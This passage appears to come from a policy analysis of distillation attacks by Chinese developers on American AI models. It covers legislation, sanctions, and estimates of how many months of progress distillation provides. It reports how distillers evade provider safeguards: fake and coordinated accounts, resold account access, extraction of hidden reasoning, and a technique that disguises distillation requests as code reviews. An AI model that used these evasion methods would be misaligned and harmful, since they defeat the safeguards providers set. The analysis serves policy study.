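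The more modest AI Cyber Defense Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology agree with industry on a definition of distillation attacks and publish voluntary standards for preventing them. The bill went to the House science committee, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

### Should the law punish distillation or fraud?

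Anthropic wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal "to secure our lead" and to treat it as severely as violations of chip export controls, according to AI Under Heaven, a newsletter about Chinese AI. Wilful export violations carry up to 20 years in prison. Under such a statute, prosecutors would not have to argue that distillation is hacking or trade-secret theft, and the law could cover buyers who never accepted Anthropic's terms.

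Congress would have to decide what counts as industrial scale. A threshold of a million exchanges would not have covered the small Shanghai project mentioned earlier, and a company could try to stay under any threshold by dividing the work among affiliates. A much lower threshold would cover ordinary research. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the law, which would restrict its competitors.

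Fedasiuk argues that the government should sanction Chinese developers for industrial-scale fraud but not ban distillation itself. He says a ban would be unenforceable, because any legitimate customer can turn saved answers into training data. He adds that if nobody could distill models, two or three leading companies would be protected and everyone else would be worse off. He thinks existing law already gives the government the powers it needs, so it wouldn't have to wait for Congress. He expects enforcement to slow Chinese developers but not stop them, because they also do serious research of their own.

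Fedasiuk's test is easier to apply than Anthropic's because investigators can show that a company used false names or thousands of coordinated accounts without measuring how much its model gained. The test would also spare an honest customer who broke only the competing-model clause. But developers could buy more of their data from vendors, and the government would then have to prove that the developers knew how the vendors got it.

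The Just Security article favors escalating in stages, from the Entity List through partial sanctions to full blocking. The first stage would add little for Zhipu and SenseTime, which are already on the Entity List.

There is less disagreement about antitrust law. Bloomberg reported in April that developers were sharing little information about distillation because they weren't sure what competition law allowed. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission reassured companies that they could share information about cyberattacks. Just Security and Sokhansanj both support similar guidance for distillation. It would help providers find accounts used for distillation without punishing anyone's customers.

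### Objections to penalties

Sokhansanj's main objection is that calling distillation theft could create a new property right in text that nobody owns. Courts and legislators might first apply the right against Chinese companies with false accounts, then against any American developer that learns from a competitor's model. Companies that built their models by learning from other people's work could then stop others from doing the same with their models. He favors using computer-fraud law against false accounts and having the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation study how much distillation contributes to dangerous capabilities before Congress goes further.

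Some of the evidence he relied on in July 2026 has since changed. He noted that Anthropic had attributed relatively few exchanges to DeepSeek, one of China's strongest developers, which suggested that heavy distillation wasn't necessary. Anthropic's September figure for DeepSeek was far higher. He also found no evidence that distillers were obtaining full hidden reasoning, but Anthropic now says Moonshot did. Both updates are Anthropic's own claims, and neither shows how much the models improved, so his argument for a study still holds.

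Researchers have reason to worry about H.R. 8283. The original text covers any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack, whatever their country. If a doctoral student in Zurich trained a small model on 10,000 Claude answers in breach of Anthropic's terms, the bill would seem to cover her. The government would be unlikely to sanction her, but her university might forbid the project anyway. The Center for Data Innovation supports action against large-scale copying but wants Congress to change the bill so it doesn't discourage legitimate research.

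American companies that use Chinese open-weight models could also suffer. Suppose a software company in Texas has built its customer-service tool on Kimi and the Treasury then blocks Moonshot. The company already has the model's weights and can run them without contacting Moonshot, but its lawyers would have to decide whether it could keep relying on Moonshot's licence, download a security fix or pay a hosting company that has a contract with Moonshot. The company might have a defence, because IEEPA exempts "informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they stopped the first Trump administration from restricting TikTok in 2020. But it is uncertain whether the exemption covers model weights, and many businesses would switch models rather than pay for a legal case to find out.

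The government could reduce the damage by giving users time to switch or by issuing a general licence for models that are already public. Cloud providers have separately complained about the cost of checking customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in July that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models, though his company benefits when more people run AI models from any country.

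### China's response

Chinese officials defend distillation as standard practice. On 1 August 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, rejected the charge of intellectual-property theft and presented distillation as a way to keep AI development open to all countries against American "hegemonic behaviour". AI Under Heaven interprets the article as an endorsement of distillation. If that reading is right, Chinese companies have little reason to expect punishment at home, whatever officials told their American counterparts in Chengdu.

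Thinking Machines' reported use of Kimi and Musk's admission about xAI give Beijing a reasonable complaint about double standards. H.R. 8283 wouldn't affect xAI, because it covers only foreign attackers. The Thinking Machines example supports the complaint less, because Moonshot published Kimi's weights for others to use, while Anthropic bars Chinese companies from Claude.

*US warned over AI sanctions threat* (China Daily, 2026) reports that Beijing also publicly warned Washington against acting on Bessent's threat. Beijing could retaliate under a 2021 law that allows it to punish companies that help carry out foreign sanctions. It could also restrict exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need, as it did in 2025. A Treasury secretary would have to weigh the risk of retaliation against the benefit of sanctioning one AI developer. This may help explain why the July threats had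 not led to sanctions by the time Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November.

### ByteDance's ban and the evidence on deterrence

ByteDance offers the best evidence that American pressure can change a Chinese company's behaviour. At a meeting of its AI division in July, Zhang Yiming banned staff from distilling any model that ByteDance hadn't made. The Information reported that the company wanted to avoid angering the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost instead emphasised Zhang's belief that copying Claude would not let ByteDance overtake it.

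Both motives are plausible. ByteDance has large businesses abroad and would lose more from sanctions than a company that earns its money in China. But according to AI Under Heaven, ByteDance had already prohibited the distillation of closed models in 2023, after using OpenAI's products for this purpose. The July ban therefore mainly extended the prohibition to other companies' open-weight models. The American threats concern closed models, so Zhang's wish to make ByteDance do its own research explains the extension better than fear of sanctions does. A simple rule against all outside models might also be easier to enforce and to defend in Washington.

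ByteDance may have been unusually easy to deter. It wasn't among the companies that Anthropic or the three agencies accused, and it can afford more computing power than smaller developers. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that other labs distilled Claude because they were short of chips and good data and wanted "just to be fast". The threat of US penalties doesn't remove those pressures.

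The accused companies showed less sign of restraint. By Anthropic's account, Alibaba's first disclosed campaign began a day before the White House memorandum and continued for weeks after it. The attempts to extract OpenAI's hidden reasoning, which OpenAI linked mainly to people associated with Moonshot, came in the two days after Bessent's post. A company can't redesign its training in a day, so this timing is only weak evidence of how the companies would respond to a lasting threat. It suggests that some people associated with Moonshot didn't think sanctions were likely enough to make them stop at once, even though the White House had accused the company by name two days earlier.

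## How many months distillation gives a follower

Zhang Yiming acknowledged that ByteDance's ban on distillation was causing the company to fall behind, Hindustan Times reports, but the newspaper doesn't say by how many months. No developer has published a comparison of the same leading model trained with and without a rival's outputs, so every estimate of the benefit of distillation is indirect. The best-known estimate, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the gain for Chinese developers at about six and a half months. That is near the top of the range the evidence supports. The same calculation gives about two months under somewhat different assumptions about chips and about how far behind the Chinese models are.

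### How far behind the Chinese models are

The capability gap is the number of months since the leaders' models first performed as well as the follower's best model does today. If Kimi reaches a score in December that Claude reached in May, the gap is seven months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures the gap on an index that combines many tests. It found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. More recently, Epoch put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

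Comparing any single pair of models gives only a rough estimate of the gap. Epoch gave GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a score of 152.0, and DeepSeek-V3.2, released the same month, 144.6. If the best American score rises by 15 points a year, that difference is worth about six months. But Epoch's uncertainty range for DeepSeek's model ran from 141.0 to 147.2, so the gap could be anywhere from four to nine months. Estimates made a few weeks apart can also differ considerably, because the gap grows until a Chinese developer releases a better model and then drops at once.

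The measured lag also depends on the test. When Zhipu announced GLM-5.2 in June 2026, a comparable Western model was about four months old, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Havard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests, whose questions anyone can read, and eight to ten months behind on private ones. He thinks Chinese developers "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to.

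Distillation may contribute to this, because training on a teacher model's answers to exam-like questions produces a model that is good at exams. The White House made a similar complaint in its April memorandum, saying that distillation lets foreign companies release products that "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" (quoted in Lebovic, 2026, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*). If that is right, the months a follower gains on a public index overstate what it gains in practical ability.

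Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. It used data from METR, a research group that rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time. But the estimate doesn't compare Chinese models with American ones, and Mozilla campaigns for open models, as Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* points out.

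Some measures can't be converted into months. The Next Web (2026) reports that the gap has shrunk to 2.7%, citing Stanford's AI Index. The percentage seems to come from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 there, and ByteDance's best model was rated 1,464. The difference is 2.7% of the lower rating, but a percentage means little on a scale with an arbitrary zero. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer Claude about 56% of the time.

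Public release dates probably make the gap look shorter than it is. ChinaTalk argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their strongest models for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. Suppose Anthropic finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and Moonshot finishes and releases an equally good one in September. The releases are five months apart, but Moonshot reached that level eight months after Anthropic. ChinaTalk's author personally estimates that this adds two months to Epoch's average, for a gap of nine months. Rivals can't use the API to distill a model before its release, so distillation by paying customers can't shorten that part of the lead.

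The time a follower needs to reach the leaders' current level may differ from the number of months it is behind. If Moonshot is six months behind and improves as fast as Anthropic, it needs six months. At half Anthropic's speed, it needs a year. Mozilla calculated that open models are improving faster than closed ones, with the length of task they can handle doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. In 4.4 months, closed models gain 4.4/5.5 = 0.8 of a doubling. Open models would cover that in 0.8 × 3.9, or about three months, although the closed models would have improved further by then.

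When a provider cuts off a follower that has been distilling its models, the follower keeps the model it already has, so the capability gap does not change immediately. If the follower's progress then slows, the gap grows over the following months.

### Converting chips into months

IFP has published two sets of figures. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan et al., August 2026) says the United States has ten times as much AI computing power as China and a lead of about eight months. It says countering distillation could add about seven more months, but it takes that figure from an unnamed "US industry estimate" and doesn't explain how it was calculated. American AI companies want the government to act against distillation, so they have an interest in a high number.

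IFP's later estimate, as ChinaTalk describes it, starts from computing power. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese developers rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation lets the Chinese developers make up about 6.5 of those months. The remaining 6.5 months match how far Chinese models trail on dozens of tests, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

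The steps are easier to check as a formula. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods that use it. If the leaders have $R$ times as much of it as the follower, and theirs grows at a monthly rate $g$, their lead in months is

$$m=\frac{\ln R}{\ln(1+g)}$$

With $R=16$ and $m=13$, $g$ comes to about 0.24, so effective compute grows by 24% a month, or about 13-fold a year. Developers could get there by using four times as much compute each year with methods a little more than three times as efficient. Recovering 6.5 months is then worth

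$$1.24^{6.5}\approx 4$$

Distillation would therefore help a Chinese developer as much as quadrupling its chips, a comparison 80,000 Hours also makes. A twofold gain would give the developer only about 3.3 months.

The result depends heavily on the 16-fold advantage, which is hard to measure. IFP's own figure in August was tenfold. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese companies rent chips in other countries, smuggle some, and in 2026 bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards designed for gaming and design work. An estimate can easily miss some of these chips or give them too much weight. Comparing total computing power can also mislead, because several American developers repeat much of the same work, and the gap depends on how much computing power one company can put into its best model. However, Hindustan Times reports that America's tech giants each have more advanced chips than all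 their Chinese competitors combined, which supports a large ratio even between single companies.

The table shows how the estimate changes if the advantage is larger or smaller and effective compute still grows by 24% a month. The last two columns show the lead that compute alone would produce minus the real gap. Distillation and any other help could account for the difference.

| American compute advantage | Lead from compute alone | Remainder if the real gap is 7 months | Remainder if the real gap is 9 months |
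|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 9.8 months | 2.8 months | 0.8 months |
| 10-fold | 10.8 months | 3.8 months | 1.8 months |
| 16-fold | 13.0 months | 6.0 months | 4.0 months |
| 32-fold | 16.3 months | 9.3 months | 7.3 months |

IFP's 6.5 months fits the third row if the gap is as short as public releases suggest. Adding ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased models leaves only four months, and also including IFP's August figure for compute leaves less than two.

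The growth rate is uncertain too. The August figures combine a tenfold compute advantage with an implied lead of 15 months without distillation. If compute explained all of that lead, effective compute would be growing by only 17% a month, and a 16-fold advantage would give a lead of 18 months. IFP's later figures combine a larger compute advantage with a shorter lead. The two sets of figures don't directly contradict each other, because the August report didn't derive its lead from compute, but the comparison shows that the evidence only loosely supports converting a compute advantage into months of lead.

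IFP also has to assume that both sides use their chips equally well. If Chinese developers got twice as much out of each chip, the lead from compute alone would be 3.3 months shorter, leaving fewer months to attribute to distillation. If the Americans were twice as efficient, the lead would be 3.3 months longer. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thinks Chinese developers are probably slightly more efficient because they have to be. ChinaTalk leans the other way. It cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason to expect developers with few chips to find better methods faster than those with many, since a company with more chips can run more experiments.

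### What DeepSeek's student models can show

IFP used what evidence it could find, including DeepSeek's experiments with R1, to estimate how much of the 13 months a follower recovers through distillation. In the experiment mentioned in the first section, training on 800,000 examples raised a small model's mathematics score from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times.

Converting that large gain into months requires estimating how much more compute the small model would have needed to reach 45.8% without a teacher. DeepSeek's paper on R1 contains a more useful comparison, in which training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples from R1 improved it more than large-scale reinforcement learning did. The copy trained on R1's examples scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, while the copy trained with reinforcement learning scored 47.0%.

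It is less clear what a teacher is worth to a company building a model close to the leaders':

- DeepSeek owned the teacher. It could read every reasoning trace, generate as many as it liked and keep the best. A rival using Claude normally has neither full traces nor secure access.
- The students had far more to learn. A model that scores 15% can copy basic methods from its teacher. A model that already solves most of the problems has to learn from the few that only the teacher can solve.
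- The test consisted of mathematics problems with exact answers. It doesn't measure how well a model repairs a large program over several hours, and there is no reason why the same number of months should apply to both.
- The distilled students had no reinforcement learning of their own. Chinese developers do use it, and in the OpenAI study described earlier, most of the advantage of seeing full traces disappeared once both students had been through it.

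The experiments may also understate the benefit because the student was small. Fist and colleagues argue that the smaller a student is compared with its teacher, the less it can learn, which is one of their reasons for restricting chips. A large Chinese model might therefore learn more from Claude than a small one did from R1. Some of these differences would raise the estimate and others would lower it, so the R1 results are better evidence that distillation can replace a lot of compute than that it replaces a factor of four.

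### Following without distilling

Staying a few months behind gives a developer benefits besides access to the leader's outputs. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. Leading developers pay a premium for new training datasets and reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises. Sellers often offer them more widely and far more cheaply some months later. If an American company pays $10 million for a set of coding environments and a Chinese company later pays $1 million for the same set, the Chinese company can spend the other $9 million on computing power. Followers can also read what the leaders publish, hire people who know what worked, hear gossip at parties in San Francisco, or steal secrets.

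Even knowing that something is possible saves time. Epoch AI notes that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several developers also built reasoning models soon after OpenAI released o1. Leading developers also show others what to work on. *The Imitation Trap*, from the newsletter AI Under Heaven, cites a source who said DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI hadn't launched ChatGPT. Restricting API access could not have prevented that kind of influence.

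ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American ones in any of these ways. That is almost exactly Epoch's seven months plus IFP's 6.5 months for distillation, so it adds nothing for cheaper data, published research or theft. ChinaTalk suspects that all forms of following together give somewhat more than 6.5 months, but doesn't say how much more. The estimate also doesn't seem to include the two months for unreleased models.

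IFP's 13-month estimate assumes that Chinese developers have a sixteenth of the chips but the same training methods as American companies. Chinese developers learned some of those methods by watching them, so an isolated China would be more than 13 months behind. IFP's figure for distillation is too high if cheaper data or stolen secrets explain part of the difference between the lead predicted from compute and the lead Epoch observes.

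Saif Khan, a co-author of the August report, later gave Hindustan Times a more cautious estimate. The newspaper put the gap at three to six months, and Khan said it could "almost double" without distillation. Distillation would therefore shorten the gap by a little less than three months at the low end and a little less than six at the high end. His estimate isn't independent of IFP's work, but it shows how much the answer depends on the starting gap.

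### The case for a smaller effect

In an analysis written in February 2026, on the day of Anthropic's first disclosure, Lambert judged that 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next large model, V4, and that a small team had probably collected them without most of the company knowing. He took the MiniMax and Moonshot campaigns more seriously. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, they would have produced 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on, used 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, and he considered ten times that a reasonable size for such a dataset. The two companies could therefore have improved their models meaningfully.

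Anthropic's September figures weaken the objection about volume. On Lambert's assumptions, about 190 million exchanges would contain 2 to 5 trillion tokens. The amount of distinct text is much smaller, because each request in a long coding task repeats the conversation so far. Even so, the distillers probably had more data than they could use well. Lambert's prediction about V4 may still be right. DeepSeek had released V4 Pro by May, so the 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to the company in July can't have helped train it. Unless DeepSeek collected a lot that Anthropic missed, or relied on other providers, it built one of China's strongest models with little help from Claude.

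His argument that a student still has to practise on its own attempts doesn't depend on volume. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3 gives an idea of how much this practice can help. A small model that trained on a larger one's finished answers scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. It scored 74.4% when it wrote its own attempts and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each token, which took about a tenth of the compute that reinforcement learning would have needed. Alibaba could do this because it owned both models, whereas API customers generally don't get those probabilities. Researchers at Microsoft have since developed a version that needs only the teacher's text, so the gap may shrink, but for now a rival probably has to use its own chips to close much of it.

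Lambert concluded that distillation isn't a crucial factor in what Chinese developers achieve after pretraining, and that its effect would be hard to express as a time gap. He still sees it as a useful way to get more compute for companies that have money but can't buy enough chips, which is close to how IFP treats it. They disagree over whether anyone can quantify its effect.

Sokhansanj raises a similar objection about evidence in calling for a study before Congress goes further. The accusers have published how many exchanges and accounts were involved and which skills rivals targeted, but not how much any rival's model improved. An American developer could test this without China's cooperation. It could train one copy of a large Chinese open-weight base model on ten million of its own model's exchanges, chosen to resemble those in a known campaign. It could train a second copy with the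 same amount of compute but no outputs from the American model, and compare the two on private tests. The test would be expensive and would miss what the Chinese company does differently, but it would be much closer to the real situation than a small model learning mathematics from R1.

Kyle Chan told the House committee on China in April that distillation campaigns were serious but did "not fully explain" how Chinese developers had built world-class models. He argued in his written testimony that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, is much more alarmed and calls distillation theft, but he too describes it as "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, according to Just Security.

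ByteDance is the closest thing to a natural experiment. It prohibited the distillation of closed models in 2023, AI Under Heaven reported, yet it had the best Chinese model on Arena in March 2026. If its staff obeyed the rule, a developer can lead the Chinese field without training on Claude or GPT. But ByteDance can afford more chips than most of its Chinese rivals, Arena voters reward pleasant answers as well as correct ones, and until July its staff may have been free to distill other companies' open-weight models, some of which had allegedly learned from Claude. Zhang's admission that the company was falling behind suggests that avoiding distillation set it back, though he may have been comparing ByteDance with rivals that had started to distill more.

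The best evidence for a large effect comes from coding. ChinaTalk finds that Chinese developers are closest to the American ones in agentic coding, where they also appear to have followed them most. A distiller can concentrate on one skill because it chooses what to ask the teacher and how often, as CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains. However, models can also practise coding without a teacher, since a test shows whether a program works. The small gap in coding could therefore be due to distillation or to Chinese developers being good at reinforcement learning.

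### The dispute over Kimi K3

People on both sides of the argument cite Kimi K3. Moonshot claims the model performs about as well as the best American ones, such as Claude Fable. Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that it is probably the most capable Chinese model, but that a joint assessment by the American and British governments put it closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities. The White House says Moonshot trained the model with data taken from American developers, while Moonshot credits a new architecture for its performance.

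Distillation can't account for all of K3. Its files take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware. At roughly four bits per parameter, that is about three trillion parameters. Moonshot had to pretrain a model of that size, because Claude's answers couldn't replace pretraining and would be useful mainly in the later stages of training.

The timing also limits how much K3 could have learned from Claude Fable 5, one of the models that the three American agencies say it was distilled from. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. Hindustan Times reported that on 12 June the Trump administration banned non-Americans from using it, and Anthropic switched off access for everyone. Moonshot released K3 in July, so it could have had Fable 5's answers for a few weeks at most, which is long enough to fine-tune a model but not to design and pretrain one. Moonshot had more time to use older Claude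 models, and the agencies say that it used many.

The White House also accuses Moonshot of training K3 in Thailand on Nvidia GB300 chips, which are among the most advanced available. Fist and colleagues say Moonshot used the chips through cloud services, access that American rules still allowed. If that is true, Moonshot had much better hardware than a Chinese developer was supposed to have, and the chips explain some of what people attribute to distillation. An estimate that ignores them would overstate how much Moonshot gained by distilling Claude.

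K3's six-month lag in cyber is inconclusive evidence about distillation. A distilled model might lag there because American models refuse many hacking requests, so a rival can collect fewer good answers. But the lag is close to Epoch's average for Chinese models, so K3 isn't unusually weak in cyber. Lebovic argues that distilled models are no longer consistently inferior to American ones, citing the cyber capabilities of Zhipu's GLM 5.1.

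Other Chinese companies also released strong models within a few months of K3. NDTV lists GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Qwen3.8 Max. The companies may have improved together because they all learned from Claude, or because they read each other's papers and could download many of each other's models. K3 is good evidence of Moonshot's engineering skill, but it provides little evidence of how many months later the same engineers would have released it without outputs from American models.

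### The estimates compared

IFP's method attributes about two to six months of catch-up to distillation and other factors that help Chinese developers combined, if the American compute advantage is 10-fold to 16-fold and the actual gap is seven to nine months. The industry figure of seven months is slightly above that range. The gain is probably larger in coding, where the distillers concentrated, than in skills they didn't target.

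| Source and date | Method | Months gained from distillation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interconnects, February 2026 | Size of the campaigns and how developers train models | No figure; not "a crucial factor" | Predates the larger campaigns |
| Sokhansanj, July 2026 | Review of the public evidence | No figure; wants a study first | New evidence has since appeared on volumes and hidden reasoning |
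| Fist and colleagues, August 2026 | Unnamed industry estimate | About 7 | No published method, and the industry benefits from a high figure |
| IFP, later in 2026, as reported by ChinaTalk | Lead expected from a 16-fold compute advantage, with distillation's share based partly on the R1 students | About 6.5 | Small students, an uncertain compute ratio and little room for other ways of following |
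| Khan in Hindustan Times, late 2026 | Not given | Slightly less than 3 to 6 | Not independent of IFP |
| ChinaTalk, late 2026 | IFP's figure plus an allowance for other ways of following | Somewhat more than 6.5, for all of them together | The allowance is a personal judgement |

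## How many months the restrictions withhold, and at what cost

If distillation saves a Chinese developer 6.5 months, the restrictions withhold the full 6.5 only if they permanently stop all distillation and leave the developer nothing comparable to train on. The real figure is lower, and it depends on how much of the data the restrictions block, how quickly the returns to extra data diminish, what else the developer can learn from, and how soon it finds a way around the restrictions. Nobody has measured these factors well, but the evidence so far fits a loss of up to about three months better than a loss of six.

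Access bans could also slow a rival in ways unrelated to distillation. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to develop the infrastructure it builds models with, and engineers who lose a good coding tool work more slowly. But engineers need far fewer accounts for coding than for collecting training data, and transfer stations sell accounts cheaply, so this delay is probably small.

### An illustration

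The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Assume that a follower gets the full 6.5 months from 180 million exchanges, close to the total Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. If the benefit is proportional to the amount of data, a 90% cut in exchanges withholds 5.9 months and a 99% cut withholds 6.4 months.

A student model usually learns more from the first thousand examples of a skill than from the millionth, so proportional losses are unlikely. Assume instead that every tenfold cut in the data costs the same number of months, and that the benefit vanishes at 18,000 exchanges. Going from 180 million to 18,000 takes four tenfold cuts, so each one costs 6.5/4, or about 1.6 months. If the follower still gets $N$ exchanges, then

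$$\text{months withheld}=\frac{6.5}{4}\,\log_{10}\frac{180{,}000{,}000}{N}$$

The last two rows of the table add substitutes and evasion.

| Case | Exchanges the follower still gets | Months withheld if benefit is proportional to data | Months withheld if every tenfold cut costs the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% cut | 18 million | 5.9 | 1.6 |
| 99% cut | 1.8 million | 6.4 | 3.3 |
| 99% cut, but equally good data from elsewhere replaces half the loss | 91 million | 3.2 | 0.5 |
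| 99% cut that works for three months of a year-long campaign | 135 million | 1.6 | 0.2 |

Under the tenfold rule, a follower recovers most of the benefit if it replaces half of what it lost or gets around the defences after three months. A provider may therefore gain more from maintaining a 90% cut for a year than from achieving a 99% cut for a few weeks.

The tenfold rule fits what little evidence there is better than the proportional one. Asia Financial's *Curbing Chinese Access to US AI Models May be Hard* noted in January 2025 that DeepSeek's work on R1 showed fewer than a million samples from a strong model could drastically improve a smaller one. A comparison with an actual training set also supports the tenfold rule. Cuts of 90% to 99% would leave 1.8 to 18 million exchanges, or 18 to 450 billion tokens at the 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange that Lambert assumes. Olmo 3's fine-tuning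 set had 20 billion tokens, so even the 99% cut might leave enough text to fill a dataset of that size, although long coding sessions are repetitive and contain much less distinct text than the raw count suggests.

The threshold of 18,000 exchanges is arbitrary, and the result is sensitive to it. If the benefit vanished at 1.8 million exchanges, a 90% cut would withhold 3.3 months and a 99% cut all 6.5. The result depends just as much on the starting figure. If distillation is worth only two months, near the low end of the range in the previous section, the first two rows give between half a month and two months.

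The illustration also treats the Chinese developers as one company. The campaign Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in February had 3.4 million exchanges. A 99% cut would leave 34,000 exchanges from a campaign of that size, but 1.5 million from Alibaba's 151 million. The same percentage cut could therefore stop a smaller distiller but only inconvenience a larger one. Anthropic's claimed reduction of 90–99% also cannot be used directly in the formula, because it counts only reasoning tokens.

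### What a follower can train on instead

When one American provider restricts access, the easiest substitute is another. According to Reuters' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development, sources say* (2026), Moonshot has begun distilling models from Google and Meta because data from Anthropic and OpenAI is increasingly difficult to get. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that their latest releases had made Google and Meta attractive to distill from. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters' questions.

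The less capable the second model is, the more a developer loses by switching to it. Suppose a developer stays seven months behind the model it distills. If it switches from Claude to a model three months behind Claude, it falls to ten months behind Claude, and Anthropic's defences have withheld three months. If the second model is as good as Claude, they have withheld nothing. One well-defended provider therefore achieves little by itself. According to Interconnects, there are plenty of places to distill mathematics from, but in February 2026 no other model quite matched Claude Opus 4.6 at long tasks with tools. Lambert expected that advantage to shrink within months.

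Followers can also buy other people's conversations with the model. According to Anthropic's claims about SenseTime, vendors sell them, and some collections are available without a vendor. Colville, in *Moonshot, Revisited*, mentions datasets on Hugging Face that their sellers or authors openly market as outputs of Claude Fable 5 for distillation. However, buyers can't choose the questions and may be paying for a weaker model's answers sold as Claude's. Recorded conversations with the newest models also lack the hidden reasoning.

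A developer that downloads an open-weight model can read its full reasoning, generate as many examples as its chips allow and see the probability of every token, and no provider can close its account. But the best open-weight model is Moonshot's own Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tom's Hardware reports that it scores 47 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Moonshot therefore can't use Kimi to catch up with Anthropic, although Zhipu or Xiaomi could use it to catch up with Moonshot.

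A follower also keeps the data it has already saved. Colville reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested Kimi K3 and concluded that Moonshot had trained it on data from an older Claude model and not from Fable 5. The White House had said the data came from Fable 5. If Greenblatt is right, an older model's answers were still good enough to train one of China's strongest models. Saved answers lose value as the leading models improve, because they don't contain skills that only newer models have. The tasks and tests saved with them stay useful longer, because a student model can practise on them without a teacher.

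Some developers are also changing what they ask American models to do. SBS's *"우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체*, a South Korean broadcaster's summary of an investigation by The Information, describes one company's method, as explained by an employee. The company gives the same question to an American model and to its own model, then has the American model list the problems in the other's answer and suggest corrections. It repeats this to improve quality. The method doesn't require the teacher's hidden reasoning. It also focuses on the student's own mistakes, which a teacher's finished answers don't contain, so each exchange may be more useful than an ordinary one. To the provider, the requests look like a programmer asking for a code review.

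### Why the effect appears late

Tighter defences don't make an existing model worse, and the next release may be trained on data that the developer collected before the defences took effect. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July. Anthropic introduced its main defences between late August and October, and OpenAI followed in November. Kimi K4 would be the first major Kimi model that Moonshot prepared mostly under these defences. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that K4 might not appear until mid-2027.

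Restrictions should affect smaller updates sooner. Kyle Chan, the Brookings Institution researcher who testified to Congress in April, told VOA that efforts against distillation would have a nearer-term impact because they affect "post-training for intermediary model releases", Lin reports. Post-training covers the stages after pretraining, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company can repeat it on the same base model every few months, so it needs fresh data more often than it needs a new pretraining run.

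Even a serious slowdown would take a while to show up in the capability gap. Suppose a follower is seven months behind and, after losing access to its teacher model, improves at three-quarters of its former speed. The gap then grows by one month every four months and takes 26 months to grow by 6.5 months. By early December 2026, three months after the first of Anthropic's new checks, it would have grown by less than a month. Epoch AI's uncertainty about a single DeepSeek model spanned about five months, so a change that small would not be detectable.

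Kimi K3 can serve as a baseline for later comparisons. The blogger thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that its preliminary score on Epoch's index fell exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. If Kimi K4 and its contemporaries fall well below that line, the slowdown could be due to limited access to chips as easily as the loss of data from distillation.

### What has happened since autumn 2026

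The most direct estimate comes from inside DeepSeek. According to SBS, someone there calculated that the company's lag behind the best American models could grow to nine months, from three to six now, if the Americans blocked distillation completely. That increase of three to six months is close to Khan's estimate and has the advantage of coming from a follower instead of an accuser. But the report relies on one anonymous source and gives no method. The estimate also assumes a complete block, so it is another upper limit on the delay the existing measures will cause.

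Tom's Hardware later reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. It cited The Information on DeepSeek's difficulties and gave the same starting range of three to six months, so its figure probably comes from the same estimate and shouldn't be counted as an independent forecast.

Reports from Chinese engineers support the claim that hidden reasoning has become hard to obtain. Employees of several companies told The Information that it was becoming almost impossible to extract the full reasoning of the best American models through distillation. Developers also said that these models gave shallower answers or passed the request to a weaker model when a question looked like distillation, and that some OpenAI models gave worse answers once an account had sent too many questions in an hour. One researcher at a large technology company said "we're finished" and that many colleagues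 wanted to leave AI training. The companies were also losing access to chips at the time, so his pessimism can't be attributed to the safeguards alone.

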